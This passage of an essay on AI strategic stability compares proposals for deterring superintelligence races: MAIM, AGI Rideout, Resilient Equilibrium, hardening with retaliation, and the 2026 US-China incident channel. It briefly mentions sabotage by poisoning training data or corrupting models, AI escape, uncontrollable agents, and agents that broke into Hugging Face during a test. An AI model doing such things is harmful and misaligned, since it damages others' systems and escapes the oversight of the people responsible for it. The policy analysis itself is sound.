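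Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to make the escalation ladder clear to each other. Barnett and Scher add that its steps should not differ too sharply in severity, and that both sides should know how to de-escalate. A state might also demonstrate that its strikes would hit datacentres rather than cities. None of this would restrain a rogue regime or an extremist group that had acquired a large stock of AI chips, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop chip smuggling.

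Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states develop more ways to carry out cyberattacks on AI projects, so that missile strikes are unnecessary. They think a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. An intruder could then poison training data, corrupt a half-trained model or interfere with the software that copes with faulty chips.

Cyberweapons are hard to use as threats. A government can parade its missiles, but if it shows how it would break into a datacentre, the owner will fix the flaw. Barnett and Scher also wonder whether repeated sabotage is possible, because states would use up their methods while their rivals' defences improved. A state that ran out of cyberweapons would have to resort to missiles or broader threats, where the fear of nuclear war matters most.

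### Inspections and joint off-switches

Hendrycks and colleagues list four ways to make MAIM more stable, which differ in whether states act alone or together:

| | One state alone | Several states together |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out about a project | Espionage | Inspections |
| Stopping a project | Sabotage | Joint off-switches |

Inspections would help a state distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a datacentre that serves chatbot customers, and leave the second alone. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, though its two most important members have left, the United States in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Because a human inspector might learn or leak secrets, they also suggest an idea they call speculative, in which an AI would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the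 owner was building a dangerous new model. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI, and the country with the better AI might be able to tamper with it.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches without describing one. Barnett and Scher ask what the "palatable and viable version" of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be. If each government could reliably shut down the other's AI projects from a distance, neither would need missiles or a nuclear arsenal to make the threat believable. However, each switch would be on the territory of the government it was meant to restrain, which could remove it. If that government started to, the other would have to use the switch immediately or go back to ordinary sabotage.

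A joint off-switch would also be a useful weapon at the start of an unrelated war, especially if the victim's economy depended on its datacentres. A government might accept that danger only if its nuclear forces deterred the worst abuses. Nuclear deterrence could therefore be necessary for states to agree to an off-switch, even if it played no part in how the switch worked.

### Making a breakout slower

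Barnett and Scher belong to the technical governance team at MIRI, where Abecassis also published his essay. They describe a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to interfere with it, and they treat MAIM as a version of this regime. The regime is stable only if states can detect and stop a forbidden project before its owner completes it. Barnett and Scher call the time the owner needs the "breakout time", a term also used in efforts to stop countries from building nuclear weapons.

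States can meet this condition by watching each other more closely, improving their means of sabotage or slowing a breakout. MAIM concentrates on the first two. To slow a breakout, Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could dismantle datacentres and chip factories, as the parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty scrapped warships. Countries might also have to delete any AI that can automate AI research, because it would allow a fast breakout even with few chips. Barnett and Scher expect this to be difficult to verify, since a hidden copy would need very little space.

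In the earlier example, a recursion took six months. Detecting it and delivering a warning took three of them, leaving three for sabotage. If halving each country's computing power made the recursion take a year, nine months would remain. That might be long enough to try sanctions or cut off the supply of chips before attacking. A state that could rely on these milder measures would have less need for nuclear weapons to protect it from retaliation.

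The drawback is that the leading state would have to destroy part of its lead. According to Epoch AI's figures, the United States has much more computing power to give up than China, and it would want something substantial in return.

Barnett and Scher don't think states should settle for the regime. They rate its risk of war as high, the same as for an American race to dominance, and its risk of losing control of AI as medium. They want governments instead to build the legal and technical means to halt AI development everywhere, and then use them. They rate both risks as low under that plan, although these are their own judgements and MIRI campaigns for a halt. They also warn that even if the United States and China could credibly promise not to dominate each other, both might rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons.

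### RAND's "AGI Rideout"

In nuclear strategy, a country that "rides out" an attack absorbs it and decides afterwards how to retaliate, instead of launching its missiles on warning.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers and propose something similar for AI. They worry about an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would have the United States

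- make its AI ecosystem more resilient, and
- develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change.

They expect this to deter conflict and protect American AI progress from disruption. The strategy prioritizes avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes and leaving decision-makers as many options as possible later. It is not meant to win the race or to slow it down.

Under MAIM, a government that learns its rival is about to pull ahead should sabotage the rival's project, whereas AGI Rideout says the government should already be able to cope with coming second for a while. That would ease the problem of the expiring threat, since a state that can survive its rival's success has less reason to attack before a deadline.

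How much AGI Rideout relies on nuclear retaliation depends on which weapons a rival develops. Conventional defences might deal with drones or cyberattacks. If a rival were learning to carry out a disarming strike, a state would most need to protect its nuclear force, for example by hiding its submarines better. In that case, AGI Rideout would partly be a plan for preserving nuclear deterrence.

### Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium"

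Mazarr bases his alternative on a different forecast, in which superintelligence arrives through "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields and by several technical routes. New discoveries would still need testing, and new products would still need factories. No state would therefore reach a point where it could suddenly dominate the rest.

He thinks the more likely danger is a series of serious but limited shocks. Someone might use AI to invent a lethal pathogen or attack a power grid, or an AI might cause harm on its own. Few of these would come from another great power, and destroying that power's datacentres would not prevent them.

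His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements:

1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They coordinate on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and the United States avoids using its new capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate anyone.
2. The United States learns as much as it can about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and about signs of misuse or loss of control.
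3. It keeps investing in AI, and in using AI widely, so that it never falls decisively behind.
4. It makes both its AI industry and its society hard to disable.

Mazarr considers the fourth element the most important. For the AI industry, it could mean hiding, dispersing, hardening and actively defending facilities, and keeping spare capacity. For society, it includes much better cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and practice at operating when systems have failed.

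He accepts that the two countries don't trust each other enough to rely on promises alone. Resilience would make the promises easier to believe, because a state gives up little by renouncing an attack that would probably fail.

The second and fourth elements conflict, because the United States would try to see everything China does in AI while hiding part of its own work. If China copied the strategy, each side would know less about the other and might become more fearful. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a fortified and secretive project as a warning sign, whatever its owner had promised. Mazarr would probably answer that a slow and uneven transition leaves time to correct mistakes, but the strategy would then depend heavily on his forecast.

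### Two halves of Cold War stability

Cold War stability required nuclear forces that could survive an attack and cities that nobody could protect from retaliation. MAIM would keep AI projects vulnerable, as the cities were, while the RAND proposals would make states resilient, as the nuclear forces were.

The nuclear superpowers could have both vulnerability and resilience because missiles and cities are separate targets. A large datacentre may be a source of military power and also part of the civilian economy, and its owner can't make the same building both easy and hard to destroy.

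Partial survival is also worth less for computing power than for warheads. In the example at the start, six warheads left out of 300 were enough to destroy several cities, but a country left with 2 per cent of its computing power would be out of the AI race. If a country spread its work evenly over 50 sites and an attack disabled 30 of them, its research might run at less than half the previous speed, even though keeping 20 sites would be a very good result for a nuclear force. Trained models are more like warheads, since one safe copy is enough to start again. Resilience is therefore better at preserving the AI a country already has than at helping it keep pace.

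Both sides still rely on nuclear weapons for what their own proposals leave out. Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as a shared vulnerability that adds to MAD rather than replacing it. Mazarr wants an attacker to face retaliation "across a wide range of tools", of which nuclear weapons are the most frightening. Such retaliation will deter only an attacker that has something exposed to lose.

If superintelligence let one state defeat nuclear retaliation, that state could destroy a rival's cities with impunity, and dispersing datacentres would not protect the rival. Mazarr thinks the danger of such disarming weapons is "not so great", so he designed his strategy mainly for a world where nuclear deterrence survives. He accepts that leaders who think the danger is greater might attack anyway.

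### Hardening backed by a threat of retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe a way for the United States to reject MAIM. The country would protect its AI projects against sabotage and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attempt. It would also keep rivals uncertain about how advanced its AI was, where to strike and how it might respond. Unlike the RAND strategies, this would keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory.

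Hardening would make the threat of retaliation more effective. In the earlier example, a saboteur planning an overt cyberattack would hold back if it saw more than a 7 per cent chance of nuclear war. If hardening cut the attack's chance of success from 50 to 20 per cent, the saboteur's expected gain would fall from 9 to 3.6, and a 1.6 per cent risk of war would be enough to deter it. By Schelling's reasoning, a risk that small is much easier to threaten believably than certain war.

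Secrecy could undo some of that benefit. If the saboteur could no longer judge the project's progress and raised its estimate of the chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent, its expected gain would rise to about 5.8. The United States would then have to convince it that the risk was nearly 4 per cent.

This option relies on nuclear retaliation more openly than any of the others, at least against a rival as strong as China. Unlike MAIM, it also requires attribution, because a state cannot retaliate for a sabotaged training run without knowing who sabotaged it. So hardening would have to be the only defense against covert sabotage. If China adopted the same strategy, two secretive, well-defended projects would be racing each other, and the threat of retaliation could not deter an AI that escaped from either.

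### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The two governments have so far agreed on something much more modest. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents, as reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), has the same two parts but refers to "artificial intelligence" rather than "super intelligence". According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

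Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has since said its purpose is to give prompt warning of serious incidents. In a speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He has suggested the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

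In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says he thinks a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. The worry is realistic because agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. If agents accidentally broke into a Chinese datacentre, Beijing might mistake the accident for sabotage. Triolo adds that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

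The channel would be useful under any of the strategies and does not depend on nuclear retaliation. It is closest to Mazarr's reassurance and to the emergency communications that Barnett and Scher recommend. The announced terms do not include inspections, a limit on intelligence recursions or a promise to refrain from sabotage. A channel also helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

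China's commerce ministry confirmed that China and the United States held a first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported beforehand, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that the two sides had set it for the 27th, apparently of November, but I could not confirm that it took place.

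Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that agreement in writing. Either government may find that promise harder to keep if it doubts that its leaders would survive long enough to order retaliation.
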